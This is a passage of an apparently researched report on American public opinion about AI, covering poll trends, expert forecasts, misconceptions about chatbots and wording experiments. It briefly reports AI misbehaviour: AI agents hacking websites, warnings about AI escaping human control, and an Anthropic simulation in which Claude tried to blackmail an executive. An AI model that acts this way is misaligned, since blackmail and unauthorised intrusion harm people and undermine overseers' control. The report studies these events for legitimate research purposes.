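| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all the change in the overall figure came in one 14-point jump between December 2022 and August 2023. Over that period, the share who felt both equally fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who were more excited fell from 15% to 10%.

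### Did the coverage after ChatGPT cause the jump?

Both the timing and the direction of the change in public opinion fit the idea that news coverage influenced it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Pew polled the public within three weeks, before most of the coverage had appeared. Ryazanov and colleagues found that coverage of AI then grew tenfold and that journalists linked AI more closely with danger. People became more worried as the coverage became more alarming.

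Changes in Pew's method don't explain the jump. Pew used the same question wording in 2022 and 2023, though its 2021 wording was different and introduced AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. It also ran all its panel surveys online until June 2024, so a switch to telephone interviews can't have caused the jump.

But a great deal else happened in those eight months. Millions of people tried ChatGPT or watched a colleague or a child use it. In March 2023, OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, and well-known researchers and executives signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. In May, Hinton left Google, and the heads of the leading companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most people heard of these events through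 the news, but journalists didn't invent them, and people would still have used ChatGPT and talked about it if newspapers had ignored it.

Comparing age groups helps separate the effect of news from that of direct experience. Older Americans tend to follow the news more closely, and younger ones took up chatbots faster, so a cause that worked only through the news should have raised concern much more among older people. Whatever moved opinion reached both groups, since concern rose by 16 points among people over 50 and by 13 among those under 30. The slight difference is in the expected direction, but with samples this size it could easily be chance.

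In YouGov's surveys, concern that AI could end the human race did not rise after newspapers around the world reported the statement about extinction. In April 2023, before the statement came out, 46% of 20,810 US adults were very or somewhat concerned. In November, after it came out, 43% of 1,989 adults were. By the end of 2024 the figure was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults, summarised in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

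This counts against the idea that every round of alarming news adds to the public's fear, but the news may still have caused the original jump. Newspapers had already covered the open letter when YouGov ran its April survey, so the biggest rise may have come earlier, and any effect of the May statement may have worn off by November. Most likely, ChatGPT's arrival raised concern, partly because people used it and partly because of news coverage. These polls can't show how many of the 14 points came from the coverage.

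### Why the figure stayed flat, and why young adults moved later

Pew's measure of worry about AI hardly moved from 52% after August 2023, even as news coverage, AI's abilities and public use of AI all grew. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans using AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, and the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. If more news simply meant more worry, Pew's figure should have kept climbing.

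Part of the explanation is that the poll question records which feeling is stronger but not how strong it is. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and badly frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Messages and experiences may also have pushed opinion in opposite directions. Zhou and colleagues found that talk about AI and health became more positive between late 2022 and late 2024, and many people found chatbots useful. First impressions may also count most, since a person who has never thought about AI can learn a lot from one article and much less from the hundredth.

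The total also stayed steady because large changes in two age groups offset each other. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park focus on the rise among the young, but the fall was nearly as large and continued in each of the three surveys.

New people turning 18 can't account for the rise in concern among 18–29-year-olds. Between 2023 and 2026, about a quarter of the group turned 30 and younger people replaced them. For that alone to raise the figure by 13 points, the newcomers would have to be about 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced, so many young adults must have changed their minds.

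Bentley University and Gallup asked a different question and found almost the same pattern among 18- to 29-year-olds. The share who believed that AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Pew's figure for this age group also dipped in 2024 and then rose steeply, so the change is very unlikely to be a quirk of one survey. The two polls differ for adults as a whole. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that attitudes in the Bentley-Gallup polls improved for two years before the share seeing more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in 2026. Pew's overall figure rose by only two points that year.

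Worry about jobs may well explain why young adults' views shifted late. The share of adults under 30 who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among people over 65, it rose from 58% to 63%. People about to start a career have more to lose from a shrinking job market, and in 2023 the threat may have seemed further off. But people who sour on AI for another reason may also become more pessimistic about jobs, so the polls don't show which change came first. Young adults also have other complaints. McClain and Park note that those under 30 are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as to say that they help it.

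National news coverage doesn't easily explain why young adults became more frightened after 2024 while people in their fifties became calmer, though the two groups may well get their news from different places. By 2026 the news was reporting on young adults' scepticism, so at least some of the coverage was following their opinions.

### Studies of people who follow the news

Researchers could instead compare people who follow news about AI with people who don't. The weakness of this comparison is that people choose their own news. Gadget lovers read about technology because they already like it (self-selection). Someone who is already afraid of AI may click on frightening stories, and editors who notice the clicks may publish more of them, so opinion shapes the news (reverse causation). In both cases, reading and opinion are correlated even if no article has changed anyone's mind.

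Polls on AI use show how misleading such comparisons can be. Users looked more worried in an older YouGov survey, where 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. But when YouGov asked about AI's effects on society in March 2026, non-users looked more worried. Of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves, 62% expected mostly or entirely negative effects, compared with 47% of all adults.

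The questions were different, which may be the whole explanation. The group of non-users had also changed. According to NORC's figures, many people who had never used AI tried it during 2025. People who had just been slow to try it left the group while those who disliked AI stayed, so non-users would look more hostile on average even if nobody had changed their mind.

Following the same people over time removes some of these problems. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, using a national panel run by NORC. In March 2020 they asked 1,936 US adults how often they followed technology news, watched science fiction and talked about new technology. They also asked how far people supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI altogether, and combined the answers into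 a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly in favour). They interviewed 1,205 of them again that autumn, then tested whether their habits in March predicted their autumn score after allowing for their March score, age, education, party and other traits.

People who followed technology news almost every day ended up about 0.3 points more favourable to AI than people who seldom followed it. This matches the coverage at the time. Of 114 stories about AI from major US newspapers and broadcasters, 55% presented it as a source of social progress and 33% as a danger that could get out of control. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict any change in attitude, and neither did talking about technology.

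Some combinations of habits did predict attitudes to AI. Among science fiction fans, those who regularly talked about technology were less favourable to AI, with a predicted score of 1.77, than those who never talked about it, at 2.65. Brewer and colleagues suggest that people may find menacing machines more fun to discuss than helpful ones. Fans who also followed technology news regularly were more favourable to AI than people who followed the news but watched no science fiction, perhaps because the news made the films look far-fetched. Adding these combinations to the analysis explained only about one percentage point more of the variation in attitudes.

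The panel is better evidence than a single poll, but it doesn't prove that news coverage changed people's views. The March score is an imperfect measure of what people thought. If a keen reader of technology news and a non-reader both scored 2.5, the reader was probably a little more enthusiastic than the score suggested, and in the autumn that existing enthusiasm could look like an effect of the news. Technology fans might also have warmed to AI without reading anything. More than a third of the people interviewed in March did not return for the second interview.

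The panel's answers also suggest that people don't simply take their view of AI from the news. When Brewer and colleagues asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 13% mentioned danger or loss of control and 9% mentioned progress, whereas progress outweighed danger in the news. People had ideas about AI long before journalists took much interest in it, and another 11% named science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films.

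The interviews predate ChatGPT, and repeating them would be a good way to test whether news coverage changes opinion. If the news moves opinion in the direction of its tone, people who followed it closely in 2023, when British headlines and much other coverage focused on danger, should have become more negative about AI. Such studies are scarce. Biały and colleagues classed 12.4% of the studies they reviewed as survey experiments, but those usually show people one text, once.

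### The warnings of September 2026

September 2026 came close to a natural test of whether news changes public opinion about AI. Within weeks, Amodei called for a slowdown, OpenAI delayed a model over safety, and the public learned that AI agents had hacked websites. Headlines about the polls suggested that opinion shifted quickly. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared on 22 September. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings, and then *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September.

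Answers to other questions barely changed. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, little changed from March. In late September, the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the share at 63% in February, and YouGov had found 71% in May. These pollsters offered different answer choices (Pew's included "not sure", which 16% chose), so small differences mean little, but there is no sign of a sharp rise.

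The two sets of results are compatible. The September warnings were about AI escaping human control, and people may reasonably have taken them as news about that danger rather than about the chatbot on their phone. But the evidence for this is thin, because almost no pollster asked the same question just before and just after the warnings. YouGov compared its September figures on AI ending humanity with figures from 2023, so three years of other events could also explain any change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys that put the same questions to about 1,300 adults each, but both ran before the warnings, in February–March and June–July, so it would take a third survey to show whether the warnings changed people's answers.

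The split between liberals and conservatives makes the news an even less complete explanation. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. Both groups could have read the same warnings. They follow different outlets, but they also take cues from politicians. President Donald Trump had pushed back against slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

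The parties' positions on AI can reverse quickly. In the 2020 panel, Republicans were less favourable to AI than Democrats, and they became even less favourable over the six months. In September 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too fast. AI had become far more capable in between, but that change was the same for both parties.

### What a poll about concern cannot show

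Suppose two people both think there is a 2% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. One often worries about it, and the other thinks 2% is small and doesn't worry. A pollster would record the first as very concerned and the second as not very concerned, even though they agree about the risk. "How concerned are you about the possibility?" can mean "How bad would it be?" or "How much does it worry you, given how unlikely you think it is?", and the pollster can't tell which question a person answered.

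In the older YouGov survey, the threats came out in a somewhat different order when people rated likelihood instead of concern. Of those surveyed, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 44% thought the same of AI. "Somewhat likely" isn't a probability, since one person may use it to mean 5% and another 50%.

In the survey that MarketingProfs summarised, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of everyone, so concern isn't limited to people who feel uninformed. But respondents rated their own knowledge. In Quinnipiac's trend figures (2026), the share who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was 47% in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026, although many more people started using it during that time. The new users may have learned little about AI, or they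 may have become more aware of what they didn't know.

Pew's Eileen Yam told the 80,000 Hours podcast that on some questions about AI, up to about a fifth of people choose "not sure" when they can. If a poll doesn't offer that option, some of those people presumably pick an answer anyway and raise the totals for worry or optimism.

So even the best polling series can't show whether public concern now matches the danger more closely. Pew's figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, while AI systems became much more capable and their makers disclosed that some had hacked websites. If the danger grew, the public may have worried too much in 2023 or too little in 2026, or its mood may have had little to do with the danger in either year. The jump after ChatGPT is just as hard to judge. People who first thought about AI then and began to worry may have been catching up with the facts, overreacting,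 or both.

Poll answers can be checked for accuracy only if the question has a right answer. Pew's question about jobs comes closer to having one. In 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more jobs. Economists will be able to count the jobs in 2046, but they will have to estimate how many there would have been without AI.

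## How public beliefs compare with tests and expert opinion

Survey answers about what AI can do are easier to check than answers about concern, because tests measure some of the same abilities. In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI could currently think better or worse than the average person. Of these, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. On factual knowledge, 44% rated AI better than humans and 18% rated it worse. The split was 33% to 28% on complex reasoning and 25% to 37% on creativity.

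Answers to the general question about thinking are almost impossible to mark as right or wrong. Some respondents seem to have used it to express their opinions of people, since 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and Democrats and Republicans were each much more likely to rank AI above the other party than above their own. AI also led the average person by 4 points, the average computer programmer by 2 and the average college professor by 1, differences smaller than the margin of error of about 4 points. Americans may think professors reason no better than anyone else, or they may have had no precise idea of AI's ability in mind.

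### Reasoning and factual knowledge

Complex reasoning is easier to check, and here public beliefs lagged well behind what the best systems of 2026 could do. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out what to do there, and was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859. The maintainers of Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, certified the proof the next day.

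The average person would probably solve none of the FrontierMath problems, so the 28% who said AI was worse than humans at complex reasoning were wrong about the best systems, at least on problems of this kind. Their answer is partly understandable because they gave it in July, before the proof. Some may also have been comparing AI with the smartest humans, or thinking of kinds of reasoning that no test measures.

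The research organisation METR measures AI by its time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, timed by how long a human expert takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why a horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI could do anyone's job. The comparison is with someone new to the work, such as a recent hire, and most of the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and produce results that a program cannot mark. A survey respondent who pictured a manager settling a quarrel was thinking of work that these tests leave out.

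The public rated AI highest on factual knowledge, but even the best models still fail fairly often. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The most accurate model in autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of them correctly. Respondents who said AI beats humans at facts were still right, because hardly anyone could match that score. But people can say when they don't know an answer, while AI models differ enormously in how often they do this.

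### Why one answer about "AI" cannot be right

Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In autumn 2026 the figure was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and for its Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. In November the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The effort setting seems to matter as well as the model, since Gemini 4 Carbon scored 11% at high effort in an October test.

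This difference affects what share of the answers a user receives are false. If a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly, guesses wrongly on a share *g* of the rest and declines the others, the false share of its answers is (1 − *a*)*g* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*g*). Suppose two chatbots both answer 70% of questions correctly. If one guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, about one in 60 of its answers is false. If the other guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, about one in five is false. Someone who says that chatbots' answers are nearly always true would be right about the first and wrong about the second, and a pollster who asks about "AI" can't tell which one they had in mind.

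Some respondents may not be thinking of a chatbot when they answer survey questions about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, but about one in ten mentioned robots and science fiction.

The right answer about what AI can do also goes out of date. In the late summer of 2025, AI systems solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and a year or so later one solved 98%. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, even the best models gave slightly more correct answers than incorrect ones. The top accuracy was 67% in an earlier 2026 edition of the results and later rose to 79%, but the firm revised the test in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

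Testers keep running out of questions that are hard enough for the top models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had nearly exhausted even its enlarged set of tasks. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks to Harder Business Tests* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped three widely used tests from its main index because the top models had largely mastered them. So a person who formed a sound opinion of AI's mathematical ability in September 2025 and then stopped paying attention would have been thoroughly wrong a year later.

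### What people know about how chatbots work

Facts about how chatbots work change more slowly, so they suit a quiz better. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research quizzed 2,301 US adults on this, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the published data. Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Only 39% knew that chatbots learn to write from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules for them.

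Even fewer, 28%, knew that a chatbot produces an answer by predicting which words should come next. The most common answer, at 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 6% believed that a human in the background writes each reply. Mishra expects the database belief to lead to too much trust, but the survey didn't test that. The quiz is also a little strict, because many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. "Looking it up" is therefore partly true, though the system still writes the text by prediction and can get it wrong.

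Regular users of AI chose the right answer 27% of the time, about as often as everyone else, and 44% of them believed the database explanation. Users and non-users were about equally likely to know what "hallucination" means in AI (49% and 52%). In YouGov's poll, people who used AI a lot were more likely than others to rate it above humans on facts, reasoning and creativity. These results suggest that using a chatbot improves people's opinion of it without teaching them how it works, although people who already thought well of AI may have used it more.

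Many people who don't know the word "hallucination" still know that AI can make things up. Only 51% of Searchlight's respondents knew what the term means. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. Only 46.6% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up, but 65.6% agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question, and 74.4% that it may be wrong even when its answer is definite. People tend to agree with survey statements, which may have raised these figures. But 67.6% also correctly disagreed with the claim that AI with an internet connection never makes things up.

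Most Americans know that chatbots make mistakes, but 25.6% agreed that generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) can tell what is true from what is false, and another 18% thought that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is good enough. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) found signs of a similar belief when they watched 20 King's College London students use Microsoft's Copilot to plan a trip and research an ingredient. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, participants often blamed their own prompts. They also trusted answers more when these came with citations, and felt no need to check them. A study of 20 students can't show how common these habits are, but users who blame themselves for the system's failures will be slow to learn how often it fails.

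*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it, based on data from several countries and six further studies. Beliefs about how capable AI is did not explain this link, so willingness to use AI is a poor measure of whether someone overestimates it. Beliefs about AI's ethics or its danger to humanity did not explain the link either. People who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need a human, and the link depended on tasks of that kind.

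Tully and colleagues suggest that companies might aim their marketing at people who know less about AI, and warn that explaining the technology may make it less appealing. A company that took this advice would have a commercial reason to leave customers uninformed. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) asks where marketers should draw the line if describing AI as magical also leads consumers to overestimate what it can do.

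### Time saved on small tasks

Researchers can also test people's beliefs about how much time AI saves them by timing their work. *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports three studies in which 2,691 US adults worked on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. Each task had an easy and a harder version.

In the first study, one group said whether they would do each task alone or with AI, and another group did the tasks with a chatbot available. The first group expected to use AI on 33% of tasks, and the second group used it on 47%. The gap was wider on the easy versions of the tasks, where the figures were 20% and 38%.

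In the second study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and 1,001 others did them, randomly assigned to work alone or with the chatbot. On average, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, a difference small enough to be chance. Their estimates for working alone were nearly right (99 seconds, against an actual 93.7), but they expected the tasks to take half as long with AI as they really did (43.3 seconds against 86.2). On the easy versions, people with AI took ten seconds longer than people without it. Those using AI spent most of their time writing the prompt and reading the reply, and 41% of the prompts were simply pasted instructions.

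In the third study, practice with AI did not correct the mistake. People who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had first worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, though it was faster on these tasks.

The studies compared the averages of different groups, so they can't show that any particular person misjudged their own habits. The participants were paid online workers, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. A newer model probably wouldn't change the result much, because typing and reading caused more of the delay than the model did. The results don't extend to longer work, and a person who overestimates the time AI saves on a sum may well underestimate how much AI could do on a programming task that takes a day.

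### How far experts and the public disagree

Where no test exists, researchers often compare the public with experts. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review by the Stanford University institute HAI, reports Pew's 2024 comparison of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. The figures were 84% and 44% for medical care, and 69% and 21% for the economy. Few in either group expected a positive effect on elections (11% of experts and 9% of the public).

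The public remains more hopeful about AI in medicine than in any other area. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey from early 2026, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 19% for the economy.

The public also tends to expect slower AI progress than experts do. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict specific events. The AI Index reports that the public's forecasts about capabilities matched the experts' in 9% of cases, and that where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

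The AI Index overstates one of these gaps in its list of highlights, which gives experts' forecast of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist by 2030 as 80%, against the public's 10%. The body of the same chapter gives the experts' figure as 18%, as does *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025). A journalist who read only the highlights would report more than four times what experts forecast.

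The size of the gap also depends on the question and on who counts as the public. In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, 42.0% of the public and 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, a difference of about 15 points. But Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), published that June, found that 16% of Americans expected a positive effect on society over the same period and 40% expected a negative one. Differences in the answer choices probably explain much of the gap between 42% and 16%. People who agree to fill in long forecasting surveys may also like AI more than most.

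### Are experts a good standard?

Comparing experts' past forecasts with what happened gives some idea of how much they know. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this with predictions that 421 people had made for 2025. They were mostly people who worked or studied in AI, recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

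| What they forecast | Level at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
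| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on the benchmarks, and better than those in the 2022 tournament, who had badly underestimated AI's progress. They did worse on events outside the laboratory, where they predicted about half the revenue that the companies earned. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models from medium to high, which it did. One miss is weak evidence, but Epoch AI read the forecasters' reasons and found that many had not expected models to give useful help to non-experts who wanted to make such weapons.

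The last row shows that insiders can misjudge the public too. They expected other Americans to think about AI as much as they do. Half of Americans tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI, but well under 1% name technology when asked about the country's most important problem.

Progress in mathematics surprised both experts and the public. In August and September 2025, a panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and that the public gave similar answers. One specialist wrote that current AI could not do this kind of creative work. In June 2025, the Clay institute's president had said that AI was "very far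 away" from contributing anything serious on the problems. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved about 14 months after the panel's forecasts.

The forecasts look less bad given the Clay institute's rules. It accepts a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so a 2027 date was close to impossible whatever AI could do. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, says in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave 2027 only a 2% chance because of these rules. He gave 2030 a 40% chance, twice the experts' median, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

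Forecasters who gave high chances often cited that remark as strong evidence, while those who gave low chances mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Mayland described his job here as being a "bullshit filter". In this case the people who took the company's boast seriously were more accurate, though the AI that succeeded came from a rival. Dismissing everything a company claims about its own technology can therefore lead to inaccurate beliefs.

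The public has done worse than experts where both have had their forecasts scored. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters both clearly beat educated members of the public on the short-term questions from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent panel survey, which asked for the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so by 8 May the public's forecast for December had already been exceeded and the experts' nearly had. The public's median forecast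 for when AI would manage eight-hour tasks was 2037, against 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

None of this shows that experts are right to be optimistic. Pew defined experts as people who had written for or presented at AI conferences and whose work involved AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about who becomes an AI researcher applies to optimists too, and these experts' salaries and reputations depend on AI. Their optimism about the economy might reflect knowledge or their own financial success.

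Superforecasters have less at stake in AI than experts do, so their views partly test whether experts are optimistic because of their stake. In the 2026 survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 57.5% of experts. If a stake in AI were the main source of optimism, the superforecasters should have been closer to the public. Experts also weren't optimistic about everything. 68.4% of them expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, almost the same share as the public (66.7%). And when experts' predictions about AI's capabilities could be checked, they were more often too cautious than too bold, which would be surprising if the experts were trying to sell something.

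That is weak evidence that knowledge explains the difference. Experts and superforecasters probably share other things too, such as education and a comfortable income, and both may be thinking of how AI will treat people like them. Knowing how fast models improve is also a different skill from knowing who will lose out. On jobs, experts and the public disagree less about the direction than about the odds. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 39% of experts and 64% of the public expected fewer jobs over 20 years. A truck driver has as much right to a view on that as a computer scientist and may know more about the trade, though experts are more worried about truck drivers' jobs than the public is.

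### Where the public is too high, too low or impossible to score

The public underestimates what the best AI systems can do in mathematics and other reasoning with checkable answers, and how quickly they improve. The evidence is stronger for the speed of improvement, because it comes from specific forecasts that turned out to be too low. Experts also underestimated the speed, but by less.

People also overestimate more familiar AI, such as chatbots. They expect chatbots to save time on small jobs where the savings are almost zero. Large minorities also think a chatbot retrieves its answers from a store of facts, or can tell truth from falsehood. The same person can easily underestimate AI they have never used and overestimate the chatbot on their phone. These errors fit the messages in advertising and news fairly well. Advertisers promise saved time, and the health news that Zhou and colleagues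 studied hardly ever explained how LLMs work. But the experiments with small tasks suggest that people could have formed the same beliefs by using chatbots, so the fit is weak evidence that the messages were responsible.

Nobody can yet tell whether the public is right about whether AI "thinks", whether it is more creative than people, or whether it will be good for society. We will eventually learn how AI affects the number of jobs. Until then, the gap between 39% and 64% is a disagreement between the public and experts, who know more about AI and also have more to gain from it.

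## Experiments on describing AI in human terms

Journalists and AI companies often write as if AI "thinks", though nobody can yet test whether it does. When Google launched Gemini, for example, it said the system could "understand, explain and generate" computer code. Critics say anthropomorphic language like this leads people to overestimate what AI can do. Researchers can test that claim with a survey experiment in which one group reads a text with the human terms and another reads the same text without them.

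### The same articles in two wordings

In 2026, researchers ran this test on 815 people in the United States who had no degree in computing and had never taken a course on AI. Nearly nine in ten had used a chatbot. Each person read a packet of three articles, seven or eight pages in all, adapted from real ones. The packet on LLMs contained an explainer from the internet company Cloudflare, a magazine feature about how poorly people understand why LLMs work, and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model. Another packet covered recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon.

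The researchers wrote two versions of each packet. One used verbs for human actions with AI as the subject, as in "AI is crafting content". The other used less human verbs, changing "the model thinks about the problem" to "the model processes the problem", or described AI as a tool, as in "AI is being used to produce content". The researchers tried to keep the meaning the same, so the two versions came about as close to differing only in wording as texts about AI are likely to. Readers answered three questions about each article, and the researchers excluded readers who got too many wrong.

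Everyone also answered questions about AI before and after reading, which gave thirteen measures of opinion:

- Three concerned how much responsibility the user, the developer and the AI system each bear when something goes wrong.
- Six concerned whether AI would match or replace people, such as whether it would manage medical treatment as well as doctors within 10 to 20 years, and a seventh combined those six.
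- The last three concerned whether humans might lose control of AI, how far testing can make it safe, and whether its effect on society is good or bad.

The researchers then compared changes in opinion:

effect of wording = (after − before, human terms) − (after − before, plain terms)

The subtraction matters because randomly assigned groups are never exactly alike at the start. On the question about society, people who read about LLMs in human terms went from 2.20 to 2.33 on a five-point scale, and people who read the plain version went from 1.84 to 1.97. Both groups rose by 0.13, so the wording made no difference, although comparing only the final scores would have suggested that it did.

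### What the Bayes factors showed

An ordinary significance test is little help in showing that wording has no effect, since a study may find no difference only because it was too small. The researchers therefore used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the ratio between the probability of the results under one hypothesis and their probability under another. If the results would be five times as probable if wording had no effect as they would be if it had one, the Bayes factor is 5 in favour of no effect. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should then put the chance of no effect at five in six. By convention, a factor below 3 is inconclusive, one between 3 and 10 is moderate evidence, and one above 10 is strong evidence.

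When the researchers pooled the two technologies, they found moderate evidence of no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures (Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2) and inconclusive evidence on the thirteenth, whether AI would be as good as human teachers. For LLMs alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures and was inconclusive on six. The researchers found no evidence for an effect on any measure.

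These results depend on how large an effect the researchers expected, because calculating how probable the results would be if wording had an effect requires assuming a size for that effect. On the five-point scales, the researchers assumed effects of roughly half a point. They also repeated the analysis with smaller and larger assumptions. When they assumed effects half that size, only two of the thirteen LLM measures still gave moderate evidence of no effect. The experiment therefore makes a large effect of wording unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one.

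The experiment also tested only part of the critics' claim. No participant estimated how often a chatbot is right or whether it could fill in a tax return. The questions closest to measuring beliefs about AI's abilities asked for forecasts about doctors, teachers and other experts, but people who already expect a lot from AI in 20 years might still overestimate what it can do today.

### A packet about AI's dangers

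A fifth group of 97 people read about the dangers of AI. Their packet contained an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, the *New York Times* story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by Anthropic on a simulation in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive over an affair. The researchers included this packet to check whether a short text could change anyone's opinion of AI at all.

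Readers came to see AI's effect on society more negatively (the Bayes factor for a change was about 147,000) and had less faith in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). There was moderate evidence that they did not change their minds about how responsible users and developers are for harm, or about whether AI would replace people.

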